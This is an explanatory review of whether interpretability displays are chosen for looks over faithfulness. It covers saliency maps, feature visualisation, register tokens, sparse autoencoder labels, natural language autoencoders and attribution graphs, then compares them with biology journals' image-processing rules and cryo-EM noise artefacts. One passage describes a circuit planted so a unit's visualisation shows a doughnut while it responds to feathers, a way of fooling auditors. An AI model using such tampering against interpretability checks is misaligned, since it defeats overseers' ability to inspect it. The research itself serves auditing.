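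Researchers can also train a model to predict which maps people will like. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) had 24 trained annotators rate explanations from 20 methods on a five-point scale, then used the ratings to train a scoring model called PASTA. In their experiments, PASTA predicted the annotators' ratings of whether an explanation was "consistent with how I would explain the predicted class", which is almost a definition of plausibility.

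Kazmierczak and colleagues then used PASTA to choose the most likeable map for each image from several methods. The chosen maps had an average faithfulness correlation of 0.0627, compared with 0.0579 across all the methods. The researchers take this as confirmation that choosing maps people like need not reduce faithfulness. The selection model also predicts this result when appearance and faithfulness are almost unrelated.

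Optimising a map for preference did more damage. RISE hides random parts of an image and weights each mask by the class probability that results. Kazmierczak and colleagues replaced this weight with

$$w = \lambda\, S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1-\lambda)\, S_{\text{class}}$$

where $S_{\text{PASTA}}$ is the predicted human rating and $S_{\text{class}}$ is the class probability. In their examples, mixing the two made the highlights slightly more precise. At $\lambda = 1$, the class probability has no influence on the map, which began to "hallucinate zones of interest" and leave out others. PASTA also favoured large highlighted areas, so a preference for plausible maps is not necessarily a preference for sparse ones.

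Some professionals dislike saliency maps. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons rated several ways of displaying an AI system's output, and saliency maps received the lowest average satisfaction score. The surgeons described two problems that a cleaner picture would not have solved. One complained that the map showed which part of the image the system was using but not how confident the system was. Others said the map highlighted the most obvious anatomy rather than the neighbouring areas, where surgery is most dangerous.

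### Do maps help people predict a model?

A study can measure whether people like a map, trust a model or understand it without measuring the other two. For example, Bhusal and colleagues collected trust ratings for smoothed models, but those ratings did not measure whether participants could tell when a model was wrong.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested understanding against a known answer. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with captions that sometimes named the object correctly. They then tested each network on photographs without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had relied on the photograph rather than the caption.

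Fifty online workers then looked at maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, they saw four images with their maps, rated how important the photograph and the caption were to the network, and said how confident they were. They correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

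The result doesn't show whether the maps were unfaithful or the workers misread faithful ones. To compare a caption with a photograph, a viewer has to add up the brightness over two areas of very different sizes, and the fireboat example shows that a display can hide most of that total. The experiment was also limited because Kim and colleagues, who were introducing TCAV, a method that tests a network for concepts such as "striped", did not give the workers TCAV results to interpret.

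In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) measured satisfaction, trust and understanding in the same study. They randomly assigned 166 graduates in information or communication technology to see maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 image classes, participants saw three photographs with their maps and estimated how often the network classified images of that class correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs it would get right.

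| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the map (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

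Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who saw Grad-CAM's maps estimated accuracy better than the other two groups, but only the LIME group made significantly more wrong predictions than they did. These advantages were small, and all three groups' predictions for single images were only somewhat better than chance. The study had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the maps helped.

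The display may also explain Grad-CAM's lead. Grad-CAM's maps were laid over a clearly visible photograph and LIME's over a faint one, while Guided Backpropagation's had no photograph behind them. Kares and colleagues showed each method's maps in the customary way, and put the original photograph above every map to reduce the difference. They acknowledge that the overlay may still have made Grad-CAM easier to use.

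The study also compared the maps' mathematical scores with participants' errors. With Guided Backpropagation, participants estimated accuracy better when the maps were more concentrated, whereas with Grad-CAM they did better when the maps were more spread out. Crispness may therefore help viewers with one method and hinder them with another. But the comparison covers only 12 classes, which differed in many ways besides the crispness of their maps.

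Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven mathematical scores. Kares and colleagues suggest that it may suit regulatory audits and safety-critical uses, although they call the evidence inconclusive. Earlier results are strong evidence against this suggestion. Sixt and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation draws nearly the same map for the correct class as for a random one. The seven scores don't test for this failure because none of them compares maps for different classes.

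Viewers can test whether a map is specific to one class if the image contains more than one object. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) recruited 200 people and showed them maps for photographs of at least two objects. Participants had to name the class each map explained before learning the answer. A map that highlights everything in the photograph would do badly on this task, however crisp it was. But a map could do well by outlining the right object, even if the network had relied on only a small part of it or on something in the background.

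An auditor also has to notice when the model is wrong, and explanations can make this harder. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI system's decisions, even incorrect ones, without making the final decisions more accurate. The finding concerns explanations in general, so it may not apply equally to every kind of saliency map.

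None of these studies varied the display while testing whether people understood a network whose behaviour was already known. Researchers could test this by repeating the caption experiment with one set of scores shown in several ways, such as clipped, unclipped and outlined. Any difference in how often participants identified the right feature would then come from the display.

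## Does appearance also guide the choice of other interpretability methods?

Saliency maps explain one prediction at a time. Other methods show what a single part of a network responds to, how a network's attention weights are spread over its input, or what a language model represents partway through a text. People have to read these results too, so researchers may again prefer the versions that look best.

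### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation creates an image that strongly excites one unit of a network, such as a neuron or one of the learned patterns in a convolutional layer. It starts from random noise, then repeatedly computes the gradient of the unit's activity with respect to the pixels and moves the pixels a little in that direction.

On its own, this procedure gives a picture full of noise, which excites the unit strongly but looks like nothing. *Feature Visualization* (2017) suggests that striding and pooling, which also put checkerboards into gradient maps, are an important part of the cause. Researchers therefore add a regulariser, a penalty on images that look unnatural:

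$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the unit's activity, $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. Suppose a noisy image excites a unit to 10 and has a penalty of 8, while a clear picture of fur excites it to 6 and has a penalty of 1. With $\lambda = 1$ the totals are 2 and 5, so the method returns the picture of fur, although the noisy image excites the unit more.

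Some regularisers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, and others favour images that still excite the unit after a slight shift or rotation. The strongest regularisers use a separate model of what real images look like. They produce the most realistic pictures, but *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that it may be unclear which parts came from the network and which from the other model.

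Selection by appearance is well documented in feature visualization. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several regularisers because earlier images were less recognisable. Regularisers can also be justified on grounds other than appearance, because classifiers mostly receive photographs, and a noise pattern that no camera would produce is little help in understanding their normal behaviour. This justifies some constraint on the image, but it doesn't determine how strong that should be.

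Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much people learn from the regularised images. Participants saw reference images for one unit (a learned pattern in a convolutional layer), then chose which of two new photographs excited it more. The references were either synthetic images or photographs that excited the unit strongly or weakly.

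| Reference images | Synthetic: correct | Photographs: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak (23 other people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strong (the same 23 people) | 64% | 73% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the synthetic images did contain useful information. But people did better with ordinary photographs in every condition, although the researchers had included these only as a simple baseline. People also answered faster and more confidently with the photographs. Experts did no better than beginners.

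Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain how units respond to natural images. The test images were also extreme cases, which made the task easier than predicting a typical response. The study did not vary the regulariser, so it can't show whether making the synthetic images more readable made them more or less informative.

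Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a feature visualisation can be entirely unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. They added a small circuit to a trained network, including a detector that distinguished photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit passed on the response of a feather-recognising unit when the input was a photograph and that of a doughnut-recognising unit when it was synthetic. The resulting unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed a doughnut. Doing this throughout the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

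That result requires someone to tamper with the network, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified one. For each class, they created an image that excited the class's output unit, then compared the activity it caused in every layer with the activity caused by photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activity differed about as much as it does between photographs of unrelated classes, and it became more similar only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a synthetic cat need not have the colours and textures of a real one. But the mismatch extended into layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects, where a good synthetic cat should cause activity similar to that caused by a photograph of a cat.

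No regulariser can fully solve the problem, because the image that excites a unit most doesn't determine how the unit responds to other images. The functions $x^{10}$ and $x^{0.1}$ both rise from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, so the same inputs excite them least and most. At $x = 0.5$ the first is 0.001 and the second is 0.93. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs excite a unit most and least doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of even whether its response to another input will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. They recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

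### Attention maps and register tokens

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, attention weights determine how much information each token takes from each of the others. An attention map shows these weights over the image, usually for an extra token that summarises the whole image. In many large vision transformers, the maps contain isolated bright patches in plain areas of background, such as the sky.

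In 2024, Darcet and colleagues traced these patches to tokens with unusually large values. The tokens had lost much of the information about their own part of the image, but a simple classifier could identify the image's main object more accurately from one of them than from an ordinary token. The researchers concluded that the network was reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. They then trained new networks with a few blank tokens, called registers, added to the input. These networks used the registers for storage, and the stray bright patches disappeared from the maps.

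The noisy-looking bright patches correctly showed where the original network's attention was concentrated, so erasing them would have made its map less faithful. Registers avoid this problem by changing the network, so the cleaner map is evidence only about the new network. The same is true of the smoother gradient maps that come from adversarial training.

The new map can also omit some of the attention, because registers have no position in the image. If the summary token gives 40% of its attention to registers and 60% to patches, a map that rescales the patch weights to full brightness hides the 40%. A viewer could then conclude that the network relied only on the object visible in the map, when much of the information came from registers, which can gather it from anywhere in the image.

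Darcet and colleagues evaluated networks with registers on tasks such as classification, segmentation and finding objects without labels. Registers mostly preserved or improved performance, and finding objects improved greatly for two of the three kinds of network tested. These results show that the cleaner representations are useful, but none of the tasks tests whether an attention map identifies the evidence behind a prediction. Smoother maps were one of the stated benefits of registers, so appearance was part of the case for using them. But registers, unlike a regulariser chosen by eye, also had measured results to support them.

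### Labels for language-model features

For language models, a short, clear label is the counterpart of a crisp map. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token at every layer as a long list of numbers called an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct activations from a much longer list of numbers, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. Another language model processes passages where a latent is active and generates a label for it, such as "words about the law". Researchers score the label by checking whether a model can use it to predict which tokens activate the latent.

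Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, adapted the randomisation test to these labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced the input for every token with fresh noise.

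The labels for the random models may have been accurate. A random network gives the word "court" a similar activation whenever it appears, so a latent can respond to that word. "The word court" is then an accurate label, but it gives no information about what a model learns in training.

A second measure did separate the models. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

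$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token $t$. A latent that responds to one word scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight words scores 3. In the trained models the average rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models it tended to stay low. The measure is only a rough guide to abstraction, since the noise control, which represented nothing in particular, also scored high.

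Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models, and earlier work on single-layer transformers had found that label scores did distinguish trained from random weights. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Researchers use such scores to develop better autoencoders, so selection by legibility is documented in this field. Heap and colleagues did not compare competing designs, so it is an open question whether this selection has favoured less faithful autoencoders.

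### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder replaces the labels with whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of a language model. One turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and the other turns the text back into an activation $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which the researchers report as the fraction of variance explained:

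$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{E\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{E\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A perfect match scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

This score does not require the text to be readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score kept improving. The researchers then began training both copies on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and penalised the first copy for drifting from that style. This is a documented case of selecting for legibility, and a reasonable one, since nobody can use garbled text. But the text's fluency therefore comes from the summaries and the penalty, and is not evidence that the text is true.

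Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score doesn't supply that evidence either. Suppose a text says that an activation occurs at words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation, and the second, which an auditor wants to know, could be false without lowering the score. Their paper contains no experiment.

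An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, supports part of their argument. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares an autoencoder that started from Claude's normal summaries with one that started from summaries Claude had deliberately made false. Another Claude model then judged whether the claims in the autoencoders' texts were true of the passage given to the language model.

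| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reconstruction training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Training almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but not the gap in how true the summaries were. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and reconstruction depends mostly on the text about that word. In another run, Claude's summaries included praise of ancient Carthage, and training soon removed nearly all of it. So the score discourages irrelevant text much more than false text.

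Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, a far larger model, did better. About 64% of its claims about the theme of a passage were true, but only 24% of its claims about details were. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the texts became more useful for predicting known facts about the input. The researchers recommend looking for recurring themes and checking them by other means. In one check, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a text and changed related words too. They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation, which changed the model's rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such interventions are evidence about what an activation does, but point out that the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score.

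### Small diagrams

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model reached one answer, with features as nodes and their influence on each other as arrows. Šekrst and Geld describe an example in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature leading to the answer "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph describes a more readable substitute trained to imitate the model, but the changed answer came from the model itself, so it is much better evidence than a tidy diagram alone.

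A full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune the weaker nodes and arrows. Suppose two features contribute 4 and 2 to an answer's score and forty others contribute 0.1 each, for a total of 10. Dropping every contribution below 1 leaves a clear diagram of two nodes that accounts for 60% of the score. If the forty weak features all respond to the same thing, such as the politeness of the question, the diagram omits an influence as large as the strongest one it shows. Intervening on either visible feature could still have the predicted effect and wouldn't reveal the omission, but intervening on all the discarded features together would reveal it.

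Even an explanation that fits a network's behaviour perfectly may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on simple logical tasks, such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true and that not both are, or by checking whether the first is true without the second or the second without the first. The networks were small enough for the researchers to test every candidate explanation. Many different parts of one network each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and two different algorithms both scored perfectly on an intervention test.

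If several diagrams pass the same test, a researcher may well publish the tidiest. Researchers deliberately prune attribution graphs to make them readable, but harm from choosing among diagrams by neatness is so far only a possibility. Méloux and colleagues note that a unique explanation may be unnecessary for predicting or controlling a network. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know which steps the network actually took, because at most one of two incompatible diagrams can describe those steps correctly.

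## What do scientific journals require of processed images?

Biologists dealt with tidied-up pictures before machine-learning researchers did. Much of their evidence is images, such as photographs of cells and of Western blots. A Western blot shows a protein as a band, and a stronger band indicates that the sample contains more of the protein. Once image-editing software became common, anyone could strengthen a faint band or erase a stray one in seconds, and journals responded with written rules.

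The *Journal of Cell Biology* was among the first journals to set rules for processed images. According to the journalist Rachel Tompa, it switched to electronic submission in 2002, and its managing editor, Mike Rossner, had to reformat some unusable PowerPoint images. He noticed that some of them had been altered, and the journal decided to check the images in every paper it accepted. Rossner and Kenneth Yamada discussed the problem in *What's in a picture?* (2004), and other publishers followed the journal's example. Elsevier acknowledges in *Allegations of image duplication or manipulation* that it based its own policy on the journal's. The Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development's *Appropriate Image Processing*, a guide to the rules in force in January 2025, describes the major journals' guidelines as consistent with one another. The *Lancet*, however, gave instructions for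 preparing image files but none for processing them.

### The rules and the reasons for them

Authors may change brightness, contrast or colour balance only across an entire image. Springer's *Digital image integrity* extends this rule to the whole figure panel, including the controls, the untreated samples shown for comparison. Suppose a control band has a strength of 100 and a treated band has a strength of 60. Doubling both to 200 and 120 keeps the ratio between them. Raising only the treated band to 100 hides the effect of the treatment.

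Authors also may not change individual features. Rockefeller University Press' *Editorial Policies*, which cover the *Journal of Cell Biology*, describe a check for any specific feature that authors have "enhanced, obscured, moved, removed, or introduced". The Japanese agency advises against retouching even specks of dust in the background, because readers may suspect that the author removed unfavourable data.

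An adjustment can hide information even when it is applied equally to every pixel. For example, if the display turns everything below 30 black, a band with a value of 28 vanishes. Rossner and Yamada illustrated this with one image at three levels of contrast, in which some bands were less clear at the highest level. The press therefore forbids adjustments that erase or misrepresent information, even if authors apply them to the whole image. The Japanese agency asks authors who clip an image to report the minimum and maximum values, justify them and explain whether the clipping hides any structure.

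Authors must disclose nonlinear adjustments in the figure legend or the methods section. The usual example is a gamma change, which replaces a brightness $b$, on a scale from 0 to 1, with $b^{\gamma}$. If one protein band is twice as bright as another, their brightness ratio becomes $2^{\gamma}$, which is 1.41 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 4 for $\gamma = 2$. The brighter band stays brighter, but readers can no longer judge the amounts of protein from the picture. A reader who knows $\gamma$ can reverse the change, so disclosure may be enough.

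Other changes are irreversible, so authors have to keep the originals. *Community-developed checklists for publishing images and image analyses* (Schmied, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) notes that rotating an image by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees alters its pixel values. It tells authors to edit a copy and to take measurements before rotating or cropping. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) likewise told researchers in 2017 to keep the unprocessed image and document every change. For gels and blots, the Journal of Cell Biology's *Submission Guidelines* require the full, unprocessed images, which readers can download with the paper. The publisher PLOS requires them before acceptance. For other images, editors may ask to see the original data, and Springer may halt peer review if authors can't supply them.

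Finally, a printed image is one of many the researchers could have chosen. The *Journal of Cell Biology* asks authors to state how many times they repeated an experiment, to show individual data points alongside averages, and not to cite "data not shown". Schmied and colleagues want representative images, with several examples where specimens vary. Without the number of cells examined, a reader can't tell whether three cells that show an effect came from a sample of four or four hundred.

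The rules also guard against unintentional distortion. According to *Reproducible image handling and analysis*, researchers who process images by subjective impression instinctively accentuate what they have found. Cromey (2010) proposed twelve guidelines, with technical reasons for each, to help end a culture of "data beautification". The selection pressure on saliency maps closely resembles this tendency, since neither requires an intent to mislead.

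### Colour scales

Colour can distort an image even if the numbers behind it are correct. *The misuse of colour in science communication* (Crameri, Shephard and Heron, 2020) objects to colour scales with uneven gradients, such as the rainbow, in which equal steps in the data do not look equal. A smooth rise in the data can then seem to have a sharp boundary where green turns to yellow, and a real difference can disappear within a band of similar greens. The paper also objects to scales that people with colour-vision deficiencies can't read, such as red to green.

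Springer requires authors to define every colour scale and give the intensity levels. Schmied and colleagues consider a colour bar essential for artificial colours and nonlinear scales, and recommend that it show absolute values. They prefer greyscale for fine detail because people perceive its steps evenly. Practice varies between fields, and *Susceptibility of domain experts to color manipulation* describes neuroimaging as lacking standards for colour.

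### How journals enforce the rules

The *Journal of Cell Biology* still screens every accepted paper. When its editors suspect a problem, they contact the authors and can often resolve it, but they may revoke the acceptance if the processing obscures or changes a conclusion. In 2025, the American Society for Microbiology described its adoption of screening software in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*.

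STM, an association of academic publishers, issued recommendations in 2021 that sort image problems into three tiers. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the third and most serious tier covers severe manipulation with unequivocal evidence of "an intent to mislead". Under the recommendations, editors who suspect a problem should ask for the source data and an explanation. If the authors don't reply about a third-tier case and the images later appear in another journal, the first journal's editor should warn the second's. Rossner (2021), in *Comments on STM "Recommendations for handling image integrity issues"*, objected that a draft of the recommendations did not address how to screen images. Rossner believes journals are obliged to check every image in every accepted paper.

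STM acknowledges that screening can't find every problem and that an anomaly does not prove an intent to deceive. Duplicated images are relatively easy to find because both copies are in print. An undisclosed gamma change may leave no obvious trace in the published figure, so detecting it usually requires the original. The Council of Science Editors' *Digital Images and Misconduct* recommends that authors report even acceptable processing, but this relies on their honesty.

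### How common are image problems?

Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, searched 20,621 papers from 40 journals for images that appeared more than once but supposedly showed different experiments. The papers, published between 1995 and 2014, all contained the term "Western blot". Bik examined every paper by eye, Casadevall and Fang independently reviewed the suspicious ones, and a paper counted only if all three agreed that it contained such images.

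They found problems in 782 papers, or 3.8%. Of these, 230 contained simple duplicates, which could easily be honest mistakes. Another 356 contained images that someone had shifted, rotated or reversed, and 196 contained altered images, for example with copied bands or cells. The researchers suspect the last two kinds are more likely to be deliberate, because they take conscious effort.

The rate ranged from 0.3% in the *Journal of Cell Biology* to 12.4% in the *International Journal of Oncology*. Bik and colleagues take the low rate as a sign that screening works. It is weak evidence on its own. No journal except *PLoS One* contributed more than 1,070 papers, so 0.3% is three papers at most. Authors may also prepare figures more carefully for a journal known to check them, which would still be a benefit of screening.

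Later surveys have mostly found higher rates. *Automatic detection of image manipulations in the biomedical literature* (2018) used software to look for manipulated images. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (2025) examined research on subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, and listed several other results for comparison.

| Papers examined | Share with image problems |
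|---|---|
| Papers mentioning Western blots (Bik and colleagues) | 3.8% |
| Biomedical papers, checked by software | about 6% |
| Those reporting gel experiments, checked by software | about 22% |
| *Molecular and Cellular Biology* | 6.1% |
| *Toxicology Reports* | 16% |
| Preclinical studies of depression | 19% |
| *Bioengineered* | over 25% |
| Animal studies of subarachnoid haemorrhage | 40% |

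These figures don't show that the problem is growing, because the surveys cover different fields and use different methods. Bik and colleagues looked for duplicates only within a paper, so they would have missed an image reused from an earlier paper. They also did not count patched backgrounds or unmarked joins between parts of a blot, though the *Journal of Cell Biology* would not accept either. Their 3.8% therefore doesn't measure how often authors break the rules most relevant to saliency maps, which are those on contrast, gamma and retouching.

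Penn State's *Image Manipulation* cites an ORI figure that 67% of the misconduct cases ORI closed between 2011 and 2015 involved image manipulation. This is a share of misconduct cases, not of papers, and it may be high partly because altered images leave evidence that investigators can find.

### Which rules transfer to saliency maps?

A micrograph, or photograph taken through a microscope, records light from a physical specimen. A saliency map is entirely computed, so its closest equivalent to an unprocessed original is the array of signed scores before the display step. Some microscopes also rely on heavy computation, which makes the contrast less sharp. Schmied and colleagues accept that for techniques with huge amounts of data, authors may have to share a reconstructed image instead of the raw recording.

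The rule on controls, which forbids a biologist from brightening a faint control blot to match the treated one, applies unchanged to saliency maps. In a randomisation test, the map from the scrambled network is the control, so it needs the same brightness scale as the map from the trained one. Separate scales can hide how far the scores have shrunk, as they do with Integrated Gradients.

The requirement to disclose nonlinear changes also applies to saliency maps, where common display steps such as taking absolute values, capping scores and using a logarithmic scale are all nonlinear. Taking absolute values discards the signs and, unlike a gamma change, cannot be reversed, so disclosing it is not enough unless the signed scores are also provided.

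The requirements for colour bars apply directly to saliency maps, and so does a rule about enlargement. Schmied and colleagues tell authors not to interpolate when they magnify part of an image, so that readers see the original resolution. Most Grad-CAM software breaks this rule by enlarging maps with bilinear interpolation.

Identical blots labelled as different experiments indicate a mistake or fraud, and searching for duplicates would be useful for saliency maps too. Identical maps labelled as different classes, or as trained and random networks, may mean that the method is insensitive to the difference. They can also reveal a programming error, such as the bug that affected Adebayo and colleagues' test of Guided Backpropagation.

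The requirement to keep the original needs adapting for saliency maps, because researchers can move processing from the display step into the method. Deleting the weakest scores from a finished map is image processing, and the full array would show what was removed. RectGrad discards most scores during the backward pass, so its full array is already sparse and doesn't record what was dropped. An adequate archive for a saliency map therefore includes the network, the input image, the chosen class, the code, all the settings and any random seed. Similarly, for images analysed with machine learning, Schmied and colleagues already require access to the trained model and examples of its input and output. *The reproducibility gap in graph neural network workflows for cell dynamics* (2026) used their checklists to assess a published machine-learning study, so applying them outside ordinary microscopy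 is practical.

With such an archive, anyone can recompute the map, which is more than a biologist can do with a specimen that no longer exists.

The ban on removing features is harder to adapt to saliency maps, because researchers often disagree about whether a speck in a map is a feature or noise. A feature in a micrograph is something in the specimen, and researchers can often check it by preparing another specimen. A strict ban would forbid filtering out a checkerboard pattern that also appears in maps from an untrained network, even though that is a good reason to remove it. A more suitable rule would allow filtering if researchers publish both the filtered and unfiltered maps and give their evidence for the source of the noise.

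Researchers also need to report how many methods and settings they tried, which matters as much as the number of images. A biologist who picks a typical cell is choosing among specimens, but a researcher who picks a saliency map may also be choosing among methods and settings, which is like choosing among microscopes by how good the cells look. A paper that reported results for 200 images, all from the best-looking of 36 SmoothGrad variants, would satisfy a rule about the number of images but leave out the 35 variants that the researcher rejected.

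### Honest images from invalid methods

These rules all concern honest reporting, and a researcher could follow every one of them and still present a misleading saliency map. For example, a researcher could publish an unretouched Guided Backpropagation map with a labelled colour scale and a count of the images tested, and archive its signed scores. An editor who compared the figure with the archived scores would find nothing wrong, but the scores would still barely depend on the class they are meant to explain.

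Newer guidance has the same focus. *The IMAGE Statement* (2026), a proposed guideline for clinical images, asks authors to report the equipment, protocol and software used to produce an image. Schmied and colleagues explicitly leave the design of imaging experiments to other guides. Laboratory scientists have to show in other ways that an instrument works, for example by testing it on a specimen whose structure they already know. Processing has sometimes created detail that was not in the specimen, even when it was fully disclosed.

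Repeating the work is also a weaker check for saliency maps than for micrographs. A biologist who repeats an experiment with a new specimen gets new evidence about the cells, and a false result may not recur. Recomputing a saliency map from the same network, image and settings should return the same scores whether or not they are faithful. Recomputing the map can expose a doctored figure, but testing whether the method is faithful requires changing something whose effect is known, such as the network's weights or a planted feature.

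## When has image enhancement created false detail?

The best-understood case comes from cryo-electron microscopy, a technique for finding the shapes of proteins. Researchers freeze many copies of a protein in ice and photograph them with a beam of electrons. The beam damages the protein, so each exposure has to be faint, and the pictures are mostly noise. Averaging $N$ pictures improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, as TU Delft's *Single-Particle Analysis* explains. But the copies lie at different positions and angles, so researchers first have to line the pictures up, often by shifting and rotating each one until it best matches a reference image, called the template.

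In 2009, Shatsky and colleagues aligned 1,000 images of pure white noise to a photograph of Albert Einstein and averaged them. The result, which *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM* reprints, was a recognisable portrait of Einstein.

### Why noise turns into the template

A two-pixel example shows how this happens. The template is a bright pixel followed by a dark one, and each "photograph" is a pair of random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The only possible alignment is to swap the two numbers. A pair matches the template better when the larger number comes first, so alignment always puts it first. The larger of two such numbers averages 0.56 and the smaller averages −0.56, so the average of all the aligned pairs approaches (0.56, −0.56). This is a faint copy of the template, although none of the original pairs contained it.

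More data makes the false picture clearer. The random error in each pixel of the average is $0.83/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ pairs. It falls from 0.083 after 100 pairs to 0.0083 after 10,000, while the 0.56 does not change.

Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, analysed the general case. Let $x$ be the template, $n_i$ the $i$-th noise image and $T_\ell$ a shift by $\ell$ pixels that wraps round at the edge. The procedure computes

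$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} T_{-\ell_i}\, n_i, \qquad \ell_i = \arg\max_{\ell}\, \langle n_i, T_\ell\, x\rangle$$

The program keeps the best of $d$ shifts for each image, so the average match between $\hat{x}$ and the template is the expected maximum of many random numbers, which is positive. If the shifts did not depend on the noise, $\hat{x}$ would approach zero. The selection model for saliency maps depends on the same quantity, $m_n$, because a researcher keeps the crispest of $n$ variants.

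Balanov and colleagues proved that the average's Fourier phases (the positions of the waves that make it up) approach those of the template, with a squared error that falls as $1/M$. Phases determine where outlines and edges are, so the portrait appears even if its contrast is wrong. For large images and templates whose detail is spread evenly over many frequencies, the average approaches a scaled copy of the template, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln d}\;x$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $d$ is the number of pixels and $x$ is the template, normalized to length 1.

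This formula predicts that the false portrait in a 64-by-64-pixel image is about 6% as strong as the noise, far too faint to see. Averaging 1,000 images reduces the noise to about 3% of its original level, so the portrait is then about twice as strong as the remaining noise.

A weak real signal doesn't necessarily prevent this. Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, studied a simplified model in which the program rotates sets of points to fit a template. Under a condition on the template, a weak signal changes the average by an amount at most proportional to the square of the signal's strength, so the template still dominates. *Structure from Noise* (2025) shows that the bias doesn't require alignment and can enter earlier, when software searches the photographs for particles that resemble a template and picks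 out patches of noise.

### The dispute over an HIV protein

In 2012, Mao and colleagues published a structure for the protein complex that HIV uses to enter cells, at a resolution of about 11 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). *Subunit organization of the membrane-bound HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* describes a cage around an empty centre. In 2013 the group published a sharper version, at about 6 ångströms.

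Subramaniam, van Heel and Henderson each argued in print that the images might contain only noise. Henderson explained how picking particles with a template could produce a convincing three-dimensional map from noise, and van Heel demonstrated the effect on random images. Mao's group defended the structure in *Reply to Subramaniam, van Heel, and Henderson* (2013).

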